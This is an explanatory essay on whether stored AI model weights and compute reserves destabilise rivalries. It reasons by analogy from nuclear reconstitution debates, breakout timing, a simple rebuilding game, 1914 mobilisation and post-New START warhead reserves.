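# Whether stockpiled AI weights and compute create strategic instability

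## When does a capability held in reserve make rivals less secure?

States and companies often keep unused capabilities that they could activate at short notice. Armies have reservists and stored equipment, nuclear powers have warheads in storage, and many countries without nuclear weapons have the reactors and engineers to make them. Some writers on arms control think such reserves calm a rivalry, because each side knows the other could respond to a move against it. Others think they unsettle it, because each side fears the other will activate its reserves first. Ford (2010), in *Nuclear Weapons Reconstitution and its Discontents*, traces the argument to early 1946, when American officials proposed spreading nuclear plants among rival nations so that none would gain by seizing the plants on its own soil.

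Artificial intelligence has added two kinds of reserve: trained but unreleased models that developers have stored, and large stocks of computer chips that their owners can switch between tasks.

### Weights, compute and reserves

An AI model of the current kind consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, its *model weights*. To train a model, the developer feeds it huge amounts of data and adjusts the weights a little at a time until the output improves. The result is a file that its owner can store and copy like any other. *Inference* means running the trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a customer's question. *Fine-tuning* means training an existing model further to change what it does, at a small part of the original cost. All of this takes *compute*, meaning chips, data centres and electric power. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), an economic study of pauses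 in AI development, divides a developer's compute among serving customers, building stronger models and making models safer. All three uses draw on the same chips, so a data centre that serves customers this month may be able to train a new model later.

A *reserve* is an unused capability that its owner either already has, such as an unreleased model, or could produce from parts in hand, such as a military model that could be trained on chips now running a shopping assistant. *Readiness* is how quickly and easily the owner could bring a reserve into use. A finished warhead in storage is readier than plutonium, which is readier than a reactor that could make it.

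*Breakout* is a move, open or secret, from a reserve or an agreed limit to a capability meant to give an advantage. *Breakout time* is the time between deciding to break out and gaining that advantage. If a state could assemble one bomb in a week but would need fifty to coerce its neighbour, its breakout time is much longer than a week. Similarly, loading stored weights onto a server takes less time than using them to get a decisive result.

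### Two kinds of stability

Whether a reserve makes rivals less secure depends on how they might respond, which strategists usually discuss in terms of strategic stability. Governments use the phrase loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, counted 49 uses of "stable", "stability" and "instability" in the main text of the 2010 US Nuclear Posture Review, which defines none of them. The narrowest common usage, which PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) still takes as the baseline, has two parts. *Arms race stability* means that neither side gains by building up further or faster, and *crisis stability* means that neither gains by striking first, even when it fears war.

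Europe before 1914 offers an example of each kind of stability failing. Britain and Germany spent years building warships against each other. Jervis (1978) recounts in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that the British foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. The Germans knew that their colonies and trade were vulnerable to the British navy. Each side had reasons to keep building, so the naval rivalry lacked arms race stability.

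Yet when war came, neither fleet rushed to attack. Submarines, mines and coastal fortifications ruled out a quick victory at sea, and each navy prepared to defend itself. The armies, however, lacked crisis stability. Each side believed that whoever moved first on land could advance far enough to disrupt the other's mobilisation, and knew that the other believed it too. Trenches and machine guns in fact gave the defender an overwhelming advantage, but the mistaken belief still pushed both governments to move early.

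The economist Thomas Schelling analyzed crisis stability at length in 1960. He observed that in a crisis, the fear that the enemy will strike first can itself create pressure to strike first. If relations are already close to breaking, for whatever reason, the way each side has arranged its forces can push them into war. He did not claim that most wars start this way.

Acton argues that crisis instability and arms race instability are one phenomenon on different timescales. A state that fears a nuclear attack can use its weapons within minutes or days, raise their alert level within hours or days, redeploy existing weapons over months, or build new ones over years. Soviet decisions in 1962 show the last two responses. Early that year, Nikita Khrushchev learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the previous summer's Berlin crisis. His worry that Soviet forces were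 vulnerable appears to have contributed to the deployment of existing missiles to Cuba and to a major build-up of long-range forces.

Acton's ordering by time is useful for analyzing reserves because a capability's place in it depends on readiness. A build-up that would take years from scratch may take weeks from a well-prepared reserve. A rival may then first encounter it in the middle of a crisis, when neither side has time to find out what the other intends.

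*Strategic Stability and Its Limits*, an essay in the Texas National Security Review, criticizes the concept, pointing out that Schelling advocated both stability and coercion and that the United States pursued both. A state may want a reserve precisely because the reserve worries its rival. Stability in the narrow sense concerns the pressures that could drive two rivals into a race or a war that neither prefers, and does not cover everything that states want.

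### The security dilemma

Such pressures can arise even when neither side has aggressive aims. Jervis uses the term *security dilemma* for the fact that many steps a state takes to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can bar the windows without threatening the neighbours, but states seldom have such harmless options. Britain needed a navy strong enough to keep its shipping lanes open, and any such navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Other governments had to plan for what the navy could do, even if Britain's intentions were good.

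Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking, and when outsiders can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. The second condition is hard for reserves to meet. A state could use the same stored warheads to answer a rival's breakout or to break out itself, and stored chips have the same ambiguity. Inspectors can count the warheads or chips, but they learn little about their purpose from the count.

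According to Jervis, the severity of the security dilemma depends most on how badly a state would be hurt by keeping an agreement that its rival breaks. When two states have agreed to restrain themselves, this is the worst outcome for either. If it would ruin a state, that state has to act on suspicion, since waiting for proof may be fatal. If the outcome is bad but survivable, the state can watch what the other does before choosing. Jervis says that such states have "a margin of time and error".

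His example is Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars, which differed mainly in how much warning each could safely wait for before acting. Britain, protected by the sea, could stop an aggressor even after it had shown its intentions. Austria, with strong powers on every side, would already be in grave danger by then, so it claimed a right to interfere early in its neighbours' affairs, and in doing so threatened them.

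### The timing test

That margin can be put as a sum. A rival can answer a breakout only if

detection time + response time < breakout time.

Detection time runs from the decision to break out until the rival knows about it. Response time runs from then until the rival has cancelled the advantage. The margin is breakout time minus both, and it must be positive for the rival to respond in time. The *response window* is breakout time minus response time. The rival must detect the breakout within this window to counter it before it succeeds.

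The United States has long judged treaties by a similar standard. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011), it has considered a treaty effectively verifiable if it was confident of detecting militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the threat. Under this standard, large violations must be detected early, though late detection of a small one may be tolerable. Gan applies a version of this condition to a pause in AI development, where the leading side must notice a secret advance and restart its own work before the other side catches up.

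Suppose two rivals, A and B, have equal reserves. Either would need 6 months to break out. The other would detect the attempt after 2 months and need 3 more to respond, which leaves a margin of 1 month. Now suppose A makes its reserve readier and cuts its breakout time to 4 months. B still needs 5 months to detect the attempt and respond, so its margin falls to minus 1 month, and A holds the advantage for a month before B's response is in place. If B then makes its own reserve readier and can respond in 1 month instead of 3, its margin returns to plus 1 month.

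The preparations that speed up A's breakout would normally also speed up A's response, so the calculation is needed in the other direction too. The table assumes that readiness shortens both by 2 months.

| | B's margin if A breaks out | A's margin if B breaks out |
|---|---|---|
| Neither readier | 6 − 2 − 3 = +1 | 6 − 2 − 3 = +1 |
| Only A readier | 4 − 2 − 3 = −1 | 6 − 2 − 1 = +3 |
| Both readier | 4 − 2 − 1 = +1 | 4 − 2 − 1 = +1 |

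The middle row illustrates the security dilemma. A has gained two months of safety and B has lost two, whatever A intended. B therefore has a strong reason to do the same, and once it has, both are back at a margin of one month and have spent money to get there.

The two sides cannot keep cutting breakout time indefinitely. If both cut it by another 2 months, to 2 months, detection alone would take all of that time, and even an instant response would leave no margin. Greater readiness shortens both breakout and response times, but it does not help a rival notice that a breakout has begun. It may even make noticing harder, since a readier reserve leaves fewer preparations to observe. This is why the literature emphasizes inspection. Jervis notes that even perfect inspection cannot guarantee that the other side will stay peaceful, but it can relieve immediate worries and give warning of coming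 dangers.

Governments also have to work with estimates. If B thinks detection could take anywhere from 1 to 4 months, its margin in the last row of the table is between plus 2 and minus 1. A cautious government will plan for minus 1, and A will too when it makes the same calculation about B. Both governments can therefore feel threatened even if both reserves would pass the test on the true figures.

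A negative margin gives one side a head start, and the danger depends on what that head start is worth. American officials disagreed about this when they debated a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb. Opponents thought the country's margin of safety was large enough to survive a Soviet lead, while advocates thought catastrophe was all but certain if the Soviet Union got the bomb first. Agreeing on when each country could build the bomb would not necessarily have settled the dispute. Gan raises the same difficulty for AI. A country that overtakes a paused rival may still lose the longer race, in which case its breakout is decisive only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself.

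Even when the margin is positive, a rival with time to respond may choose not to. In *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, Ikle (1960) argued that the risk of detection will not deter a violator who expects the gains to outweigh the consequences. The possible consequences he examined included world opinion, the injured country's political reaction, and military measures that restore the situation as it would have been without the agreement or go beyond it. In a 1961 article that The Foreign Service Journal (2009) quotes, he wrote that "detecting violations is not enough." The response time used to calculate the margin therefore has to include the weeks in which a government argues over whether the evidence is good and whether acting on it is worthwhile.

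### What a reserve might lead rivals to do

Nuclear strategists have worked through most of the possibilities while debating reconstitution, the rebuilding of weapons that states have given up. Ford's account of that debate points to three ways a reserve could destabilise a rivalry. In a crisis, both sides might race to activate their reserves, each fearing that the other has already begun. One side might attack, either to destroy the other's reserve before it comes into use or to exploit a lead before it disappears. Outside a crisis, each side might keep enlarging its reserve and making it quicker to activate to match the other's, as A and B did in the table.

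A reserve could also stabilise a rivalry by giving each side a credible response to cheating. The strategist Herman Kahn, whom Ford quotes, thought that a country able to mobilise quickly could make breakout "unprofitable" for its rival, and so could sign agreements that would otherwise be too risky.

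## Would states that kept only the means to rebuild nuclear weapons be stable?

The fullest argument about reserves concerns a world where every country has given up its nuclear weapons but some could make them again. Dismantling a warhead does not erase the knowledge of how to build one, and civilian reactors would keep producing plutonium. *Nuclear latency* is the ability of a state without nuclear weapons to make them within a foreseeable time. Many industrial countries have it simply because they run a nuclear industry. A more deliberate policy would keep weapons factories, staff and materials ready after disarmament, so that any state that cheated would soon face rearmed rivals. Ford, a former US special representative for nuclear nonproliferation, focuses on this policy, which its supporters have called "weaponless deterrence" and "virtual nuclear arsenals".

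Acton (2016), in *Virtual Nuclear Deterrence and Strategic Stability*, points out that the idea of virtual deterrence is based on the same picture of self-reliant, distrustful states that people usually cite against disarmament. He asks under what conditions states in such an arrangement would have little incentive to rearm just because an adversary might.

### Plants that any rival could seize

The *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), known as the Acheson-Lilienthal report, proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own and run every dangerous stage of nuclear production. Its mines, reactors and separation plants would have to be on some country's territory, and the drafters conceded that no United Nations guard could defend a plant against the host country's army. They therefore wanted to spread the plants among the main powers. If one country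 seized the plants on its territory, the others could take over the plants on theirs to avoid falling behind.

In 1946 the important plants were all in the United States. Other countries could either trust American intentions or start secret programmes. The drafters thought that placing similar plants in those countries would give them a better option.

The plan also dealt with warning time. The Authority would keep its stocks small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs. Any national effort to mine uranium would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge motives, as they must when they count warheads or chips. The drafters believed that a secret programme large enough to be a threat, running from the mine to the bomb, would be too vast to hide. An open seizure would be even more obvious, with a detection time close to zero under the timing test.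 *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, in its chapter on the transition to international control, describes such a seizure as a clear signal of warlike intent that would leave other nations able to take counter-action.

Nobody ever tried the scheme. The United States presented a version of it to the United Nations as the Baruch Plan, but the plan failed and the nuclear arms race followed, as the foreword to the congressional study *The Baruch Plan* recounts. Even if the plants were evenly divided among countries, the country that seized its plants first would probably have the first bomb, and later critics focused on what it might do before any other country had one.

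### Factories instead of warheads

Herman Kahn thought that quick mobilisation could make cheating unprofitable, but he was writing about a world that still had nuclear arsenals. According to Ford, he expected Soviet leaders to find the threat of an accelerated arms race very credible. He did not think the ability to mobilise quickly would make complete disarmament safe.

In *The Abolition* (1984), the writer Jonathan Schell proposed a treaty that would abolish nuclear arsenals but let states prepare to manufacture nuclear arms, and would regulate how ready they could be. He argued that earlier disarmament plans had failed because they required a world government, which almost nobody wanted. Under his treaty, he wrote in a passage that Ford quotes, "factory would deter factory, blueprint would deter blueprint, equation would deter equation". If one state built an arsenal, he argued, the states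 it threatened would build theirs, and the old balance of terror would return.

Reviewers at the time were unconvinced, for different reasons. McFarlane (1984), in *The Abolition*, a review for a peace-movement paper, objected that Schell's plan continued the policy of deterrence and did not lead decisively away from annihilation. The reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that Schell had provided no answers. Schell expected nations to keep the agreement because each would know that a breakdown would benefit nobody, which the reviewer reduced to advice to "agree to agree". The second objection is more serious for stability, because the dispute is over whether a breakdown might benefit somebody.

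Proposals from the 1990s were more specific about readiness. Ford describes a 1993 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, in which the major powers would keep a small number of weapons and plan to rebuild many hundreds, or even one or two thousand, within months. In 1997 the analyst Michael Mazarr proposed that states should partially dismantle all their weapons, for example by taking the warheads off the missiles, and keep the ability to reassemble a few dozen within days or weeks. In a two-week crisis, both sides would have ample time to put stored warheads back on missiles, but a factory might not produce anything before the crisis ended.

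### The race to rebuild

Schelling (2009), in *A world without nuclear weapons?*, asked why anyone should expect a world with no nuclear weapons to be safer than one with some. He observed that no country had them in 1939, yet governments invented and used them before the war ended. The United States had needed about five years to build two, but a country that had already made them might need a few weeks. Schelling therefore thought that a useful answer to whether a country "has" the bomb would state how many weapons it could produce and by what date.

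Schelling worried most about a major war, or the approach of one. Each government would have to assume that the others were about to rearm, and would rush to rearm too. The first to acquire weapons might use them on its enemy's rebuilding sites while demanding surrender, threaten to use them unless the enemy admitted teams to find and dismantle those sites, or strike at the enemy's leadership. It would see any of these moves as self-defence. Schelling expected a dozen or so countries to keep hair-trigger plans for rebuilding, with targets already chosen in other countries, and wrote that "every crisis would be a nuclear crisis."

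He had first raised the problem in a 1962 article on deterrence under total disarmament, two years after Kahn saw a similar danger. Kahn wrote that if a disarmament agreement collapsed and one side gained a clear lead in rearming, it might feel obliged to perform "a great public service" by ending the arms race before the balance of terror returned. The surest way to do that would be to eliminate the opponent.

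Mazarr replied that states would be highly unlikely to adopt doctrines that called for launching weapons as soon as they were reassembled. Ford was not reassured, because the faster side would have a strong incentive to strike, whatever its doctrine, unless the slower side's rebuilding capacity was entirely safe from attack. Ford also noted that campaigners for lower alert levels often reason similarly about existing forces, arguing that states with an incentive to launch on warning of an attack will probably do so despite their declared policies. Mazarr may well be right about peacetime plans, but Schelling's case is a government that is losing a war and briefly holds the only nuclear weapons. A peacetime doctrine is weak evidence of what that government would do.

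Schelling himself raised the possibility that rivals might avoid instability by agreeing on a crash rearmament in which each built a minimum deterrent, under the inspections they had already set up for disarmament. Such an agreement would be easier to reach if states had settled the terms beforehand. Brookings (2012) published a proposal that an abolition treaty include clear rules for when major powers could consider rearming after a violation.

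### The same dispute over alert levels

Governments face a milder version of this choice with the weapons they already have. *De-alerting* means making nuclear weapons slower to use, for instance by storing warheads away from their missiles. Supporters want to give leaders more time before an irrevocable decision. Sceptics answer that in a crisis both sides would rush to restore their forces, and whichever finished first would be tempted to attack, as the armies of 1914 were. Ford regards rebuilding after abolition as an extreme form of de-alerting, with the same problem over a longer period.

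Schelling also objected on practical grounds that separating warheads from missiles gives an attacker more ways to disable each weapon, because it can hit the missile, the stored warhead or the transport between them. During the Cold War the United States had spread its missiles out so that no single enemy weapon could destroy more than one. Storing warheads together makes them more vulnerable, and inspection reveals where they are. Schelling also described an awkward requirement for any preparations in a crisis, which should be unnoticeable, so as not to alarm the enemy, yet visible enough that the enemy could tell when nobody was making them.

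Bruce Blair, a prominent advocate of de-alerting, argued that a race to rearm would pass through a stage in which only some forces were ready. Those forces, together with inactive weapons that an enemy could not destroy, would act as "ballast" and steady the rest of the race. Ford called this an astonishing concession and asked why weapons on alert should be removed if they have a steadying effect. His criticism is strongest against complete abolition, where no ready weapons exist when the race begins, and weaker against a plan that keeps a few well-protected weapons throughout.

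### Hidden weapons

States might try to gain a head start before any crisis. Kahn thought each side would have to presume that the other was hiding some weapons or components, and would hide some of its own as a precaution. He therefore preferred larger arsenals to very small ones. Twenty hidden warheads would add only 2 per cent to a force of 1,000, but would give one side a monopoly if both countries officially had none. Hudson Institute's *Twelve Nonissues and Twelve Almost Nonissues*, written when the world had almost 50,000 nuclear weapons, rejects total disarmament on similar grounds, because a ban could give an extraordinary advantage to whoever held back weapons or material.

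Schelling thought concealment would be easy. Enough plutonium for a bomb would fit in his freezer, and water at the bottom of a well would shield it from radiation detectors. He believed only the fear of a whistle-blower could put success in doubt.

His critics reply that no government would leave bomb material in a freezer, where a thief or a disloyal officer could take it. It would need guards and fences, which inspectors could look for. A government that meant to use the material would also need a team of specialists who rehearsed the work, and their rehearsals would leave traces. Inspectors in a disarmed world would probably have wider powers than they have today, because states would not have disarmed without them.

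That is a good argument against a secret programme large enough to produce an arsenal, and the 1946 report had reached the same conclusion about a programme that began with mining. It is weaker against plutonium left over from before disarmament, because a state that had kept some could skip the conspicuous early stages. A disarmed state would have to live with some chance that a rival had kept enough plutonium for a few bombs.

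### What a factory can deter

The political scientist Kenneth Waltz doubted that the capacity to rebuild deters at all. "Factories cannot deter factories from producing their goods," he wrote in reply to Schell, arguing that only finished weapons can do that. One of his examples was the "Hamburg grab", a Cold War scenario that Ford recounts, in which an aggressor seizes a city before its opponents can rearm. By the time they have nuclear weapons, the city has been lost for months, and threatening nuclear war to get it back would be out of all proportion to the loss. Experts at the American weapons laboratories told Ford they had a similar fear that an enemy might plan an attack to finish before the victim could complete its first weapon.

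Waltz's examples leave open the possibility that weapons factories deter some aggression. As Kahn and Schell argued, a state that hopes to dominate its rivals for decades has to consider the arsenals they will have next year. The capacity to rebuild should therefore discourage aggression whose gains come slowly or can still be reversed, but do little to stop a state from quickly seizing a single city it expects to keep.

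Allies pose a harder problem. The United States has long promised to defend countries without nuclear weapons, and its officials worried whether anyone believed the promise even when it had thousands of warheads. Waltz thought no one abroad would believe a promise backed only by factories that could build weapons. The physicists Sidney Drell and Raymond Jeanloz disagreed. According to Ford, they thought alliances with states able to rebuild could be plausible and effective. If Waltz is right, abolition might push some of these allies to prepare to build their own weapons.

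### A rebuilding game

A simple game shows how much confidence disarmed rivals would need in each other. Two states, A and B, have the same capacity to rebuild nuclear weapons, and each must decide whether to do so without knowing the other's choice. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 3. If both rebuild, each gets 1, because they have paid for arsenals and must live with the danger. If only one rebuilds, it gets *h*, the value of a head start, and the other gets 0. The first number in each cell is A's payoff.

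| | B holds back | B rebuilds |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, *h* |
| A rebuilds | *h*, 0 | 1, 1 |

Let *p* be the probability, in A's estimation, that B will hold back. If A holds back, it can expect 3*p*. If A rebuilds, it can expect *hp* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is at least as good when

3*p* ≥ *hp* + 1 − *p*, or *p* ≥ 1 / (4 − *h*).

The same condition applies to B.

| Value of a head start (*h*) | Confidence each side needs in the other |
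|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 2/3 |
| 2.8 | 5/6 |
| 3 | certainty |
| more than 3 | no confidence is enough |

While *h* is below 3, both states prefer mutual restraint to every other outcome, and each will hold back if it is sufficiently sure that the other will too. They can still end up rebuilding. Suppose *h* is 2.5 and A puts the chance that B will hold back at 60 per cent. A would hold back only if it put that chance at about 67 per cent or more, so it rebuilds, although it would prefer that neither did. If B learns of A's estimate, it can predict that A will rebuild, and its own best choice is then to rebuild as well. This is the simplest form of Schelling's reciprocal fear. Once *h* exceeds 3, a state does better by rebuilding even if it is certain that the other will not.

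The game also shows how one set of reserves can be safe in peacetime and dangerous in a crisis. A state that is 95 per cent confident in its rival should hold back for any *h* up to about 2.9. If a war scare cuts that confidence to 60 per cent, the limit drops to about 2.3. At an *h* of 2.5, both states would hold back in peacetime and rebuild during the scare, even though their factories had not changed.

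The payoffs hold only if both states would rather live without nuclear weapons as long as their rival does. Ford notes that some states may not. A country that fears a stronger neighbour's army might prefer both having nuclear weapons to neither having them. Its payoff would then be higher for mutual rebuilding than for mutual restraint, so the threat that others would rebuild too would not deter it.

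### What makes a head start valuable

The answer to Acton's question about fear of an adversary's rearmament thus depends largely on *h*, which depends on how long a lone rebuilder would remain alone and what it could do in that time.

Suppose A and B each need 6 months to produce a first weapon, and each would notice the other's decision to rebuild after 1 month. If A starts first, it has a weapon in month 6 and B has one in month 7, so A's monopoly lasts 1 month. If A improves its factories and needs only 4 months, while B still needs 6, the monopoly lasts from month 4 to month 7. If B catches up and both need 4 months, it shrinks back to 1 month. A's monopoly lasts for the time B takes to notice plus any extra time B needs to rebuild, so its length doesn't depend on how fast the two sides rebuild if they are equally fast.

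Equal rebuilding speed is hard to maintain, however. Waltz expected countries to worry incessantly that others could rebuild faster, and to compete in speed as they once competed in warheads. Speed is also harder to measure than the number of warheads, since it depends partly on staff and practice. Even if all countries speed up equally, they have less time to respond, as the timing test showed.

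The example also shows that a plan in which states answer rebuilding only by rebuilding passes the timing test only if the first few weapons do not give a decisive advantage. If a single weapon were enough to win, the second side would always finish too late, behind by however long it took to detect the first side's rebuilding. The main way to keep the first few weapons from being decisive is to make the second side's factories able to survive an attack, so that the first side cannot destroy them while it alone has weapons.

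Almost everyone in the debate agrees that the capacity to rebuild must be able to survive an attack. Schell wanted it to withstand a first strike, and Blair thought it must survive even a nuclear one. Drell and Jeanloz considered this feasible, since modern tunnelling would allow states to bury and disperse their facilities. Ford objected that a state would have to protect a whole working system, not just its separate parts. An enemy must destroy either the missile or the submarine to remove a missile at sea, but it could stop a state from rebuilding by attacking the stored plutonium, the assembly plant, the missiles or the transport that connects them. Ford called these "showstopper" targets because the loss of any one could halt the process.

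The more steps rebuilding requires, the less likely it is that all of them will survive an attack. Suppose there are five steps, and each has an independent 90 per cent chance of surviving. The chance that all five survive is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. A second, separate chain of all five steps would raise the chance that at least one complete chain survives to about 83 per cent, at roughly double the cost. Ford's *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* (2010) notes that the United States has instead concentrated its weapons work at fewer sites since the Cold War.

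In the game, survivable factories lower *h*, because the first side gains less from its monopoly, and raise the payoff of the side that starts late. Suppose they reduce *h* from 2.5 to 2 and raise the latecomer's payoff from 0 to 0.5. Holding back is then worth 3*p* + 0.5(1 − *p*), and rebuilding is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*). The confidence each side needs that the other will hold back falls from two thirds to one third.

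Missile defences could raise or lower *h*. They can make a violator's first few weapons less useful and give the victims of a breakout time to rebuild, but they can also protect the violator from the small arsenals that others manage to produce. The German scholar Harald Müller suggested keeping each country's defences well below the combined missile strength that the rest could assemble. Ford points out that this works only if the violator expects the others to rebuild and act together.

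More states make restraint harder to sustain. Suppose a state faces ten others, any one of which could leave it behind, and is 95 per cent confident, independently, that each will hold back. Its confidence that all ten will do so is only about 60 per cent, too low for an *h* of 2.5. Brad Roberts, another analyst whom Ford cites, called the resulting danger "wildfire" proliferation. The prospect could also make governments slow to respond. Peter Wilson, one of the RAND analysts, wondered whether an American president would restart weapons production if that would set off rearmament around the world. David Kay feared that officials would go to great lengths to avoid finding a violation, because finding one would force them to make such a choice. A violator that expected this hesitation could count on a longer monopoly.

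### Keeping the capacity alive

A capacity to rebuild must also survive decades of disuse. In the early 2000s the United States tried to resume making plutonium cores for warheads and to remanufacture a specialised material for the W-76 warhead. Ford cites both efforts as evidence that lost techniques can be very hard to relearn, even for a country whose laboratories still had thousands of nuclear weapons to work on. After abolition, a rebuilding programme would have to compete with other spending while producing no visible results. Ford expects dictatorships to sustain the effort more easily than democracies. If so, treaty partners that could at first rebuild equally fast would later differ in speed. Müller feared instead that the institutions running the programme would endure and resist any later attempt to give up the capacity.

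A broader criticism of Schelling is that he removes the weapons but leaves the rest of world politics unchanged. Governments that thought a major war likely would stop at 50 or 100 weapons and never agree to go to zero. The great powers in a disarmed world would therefore have already settled their worst disputes, and they would start the game with high confidence. Ford reports this as one side of an open question. The other side is that weaponless deterrence was supposed to make abolition possible without such a transformation. If states need to trust each other first, the factories contribute much less than Schell claimed. Trust can also decline after the weapons are gone, and the factories would matter most then.

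Ford thinks, more modestly, that the ability to build new weapons can help states that still have arsenals reduce them, whatever its prospects in a world with no nuclear weapons, because they can keep fewer warheads in storage as insurance. Survivability is also a much smaller problem while states still have some weapons, because those weapons would deter an attack on the factories and a rival's hidden cache would shift the balance by only a few per cent.

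## What happened when real states held weapons or mobilisation in reserve?

No nuclear power has disarmed and relied only on its ability to rebuild, so Schell's proposal is untested. But governments have held many other reserves, and their rivals have had to decide how to respond. In 1914 the great powers had millions of reservists they could call up within weeks. The United States and Russia each store large numbers of nuclear warheads they could load onto missiles and bombers. The Soviet Union secretly kept factories ready to make biological weapons, and Iran built an industry that could quickly have produced the material for a bomb.

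### Mobilisation in 1914

A European army in peacetime was a fraction of its wartime size. To mobilise, a government called up reservists, equipped them and moved them to the frontier by train, on schedules that staff officers had worked out years before. The historian A. J. P. Taylor called the result "war by timetable", and Barbara Tuchman wrote that leaders tried to back away while "the pull of military schedules dragged them forward." On this account, the reserves helped cause a war that the leaders no longer wanted.

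In *New Light on 1914?* (Jervis, Trachtenberg and colleagues, 2017), the historian Marc Trachtenberg argues that leaders knew how dangerous their preparations were. In July 1914 Austria-Hungary was about to punish Serbia for the assassination of the heir to its throne. Germany backed Austria-Hungary, Russia backed Serbia, and France backed Russia. On 24 and 25 July the Russian government decided on measures, short of mobilisation, that would let its army mobilise faster if the order came. It tried to keep these measures secret, which Trachtenberg takes as evidence that the Russians expected Germany to react if it found out.

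The danger came from the German war plan. Germany expected to fight France and Russia together, and it could mobilise faster than Russia. The Schlieffen Plan therefore sent most of the army west, to defeat France before the Russians were ready. If the generals needed six weeks for that and expected Russia to need seven, ten days of hidden Russian preparation would use up the spare week and leave eastern Germany exposed. Germany had no slower response prepared, because its plan for a war with Russia began with an attack on France.

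German intelligence noticed the preparations. On 28 July Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, warned that the military situation was getting worse every day. German diplomats had assumed that Russia was bluffing, but on 29 July the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, learned that it had ordered a partial mobilisation against Austria-Hungary. At three the next morning he demanded that Austria-Hungary accept a negotiated settlement, which Britain was also trying to arrange. Russia ordered general mobilisation the same day, which ended the chance of a settlement.

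Trachtenberg accepts that general mobilisation cut the negotiations short, but he thinks the fear of war had started them. Russia's preparations convinced Bethmann that Russia was serious, which gave him a reason to compromise. But they also suggested that Germany would face a hostile and stronger Russia later, which gave him a reason to fight immediately. Trachtenberg sees no way to know in advance which effect will be stronger, and thinks the crisis could easily have ended differently.

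Other historians put much less weight on mobilisation. Fritz Fischer argued that German leaders wanted war and waited for Russia to mobilise first so that they could blame it. Dale Copeland, replying to Trachtenberg, says that Germany preferred a continental war to a settlement because Russian rearmament would soon leave Germany too weak to win. Bethmann later recalled the generals' claim that war was "still possible without defeat, but not in two years." If Copeland is right, the order in which the armies mobilised does little to explain the war.

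Trachtenberg finds similar thinking in Paris, where the deputy head of the French army wrote on 30 July that France would never have a better opportunity. Stephen Schuker, the forum's other respondent, answers that in France and Russia mostly soldiers held such views, and they had little political power.

None of these historians claims that railway timetables alone started the war. They disagree about whether Germany feared Russia's mobilisation that week or its growing strength over the next three years. In both accounts, German leaders believed they would do better by fighting early. That belief rested partly on the mistaken idea that attackers had the advantage, which Van Evera (1984) says gained ground in Europe in the years before the war. If the German government had recognised that defenders had the advantage, it could have waited behind trenches in the east while it found out what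 Russia wanted.

### Warheads in storage

After the Cold War, the United States turned part of its nuclear arsenal into a reserve. Ford traces the practice to the START treaty of 1991 and to a 1994 review by the Clinton administration, which called it "lead and hedge". The country would lead by reducing the weapons it deployed, and hedge by storing many of the warheads it removed and keeping missiles and bombers with room to carry them again. The Bush and Obama administrations continued the policy, but hoped to rely more on modern factories over time and less on stored warheads.

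New START, signed in 2010, was the last treaty to limit American and Russian long-range nuclear forces. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, but set no limit on warheads in storage. During the negotiations, both sides worried about breakout, in which a country quickly deploys stored weapons to exceed the limits. The treaty therefore also capped total launchers, deployed or not, at 800, so a country that kept a thousand spare warheads would have few spare launchers for them.

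It could still put more warheads on each missile. The Insider, a Russian news outlet, gives the example of Russia's Yars missile. Western analysts think it can carry six warheads, but Russia usually deployed it with three or four under the treaty. Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, added up this spare room for both countries, using Federation of American Scientists estimates.

| | US warheads, deployed and maximum | Russian warheads, deployed and maximum | Time needed |
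|---|---|---|---|
| Bombers | 300 → 780 | 200 → 586 | weeks |
| Submarines | 970 → 1,920 | 640 → 992 | months |
| Land-based missiles | 400 → 800 | 878 → 1,254 | years |

The maximum figures are unlikely to be reached. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, filling every American submarine missile could add 800 to 900 warheads. But a crew with only full missiles would have to fire eight warheads even when its commanders wanted to use two, so an increase of 400 to 500 is more realistic. Each submarine would also have to return to port to load the extra warheads.

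Estimates of Russia's reserve differ more widely. *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) repeats an earlier calculation that Russia could increase its deployed arsenal by up to 60 per cent, but its current figures of about 1,796 deployed strategic warheads and 810 in storage would permit an increase of only 45 per cent. Some analysts whom Knox cites think Russia could add thousands of warheads, because it reveals little about its stocks and may be able to process thousands a year. The United States would find it much harder to produce more warheads once its reserve ran out. Congress required it to be able to make 80 plutonium cores a year by 2030, but officials have acknowledged that it will miss that date.

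New START expired in February 2026. Vladimir Putin had offered to observe its main limits for another year if the United States did the same, and Donald Trump had said this sounded like a good idea. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentions a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, then said his country would keep to the limits as long as the United States did (CBS News, *Russia says again that it will stick to limits on nuclear weapons*). But the Trump administration rejected the offer, calling the treaty a "bad deal".

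Six months later, there were no talks. The newspaper Kommersant reported in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* ("How the American 'better' became the enemy of the good", 2026) that Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks.

Russia still appeared to be within the old limits in the spring, according to Kristensen and colleagues. The United States has taken one small step towards using its reserve. In 2025 Congress provided $62 million to start reopening the four missile tubes that the navy had closed on each submarine to comply with the treaty. The work would probably take at least several months, and it faces considerable opposition within the government.

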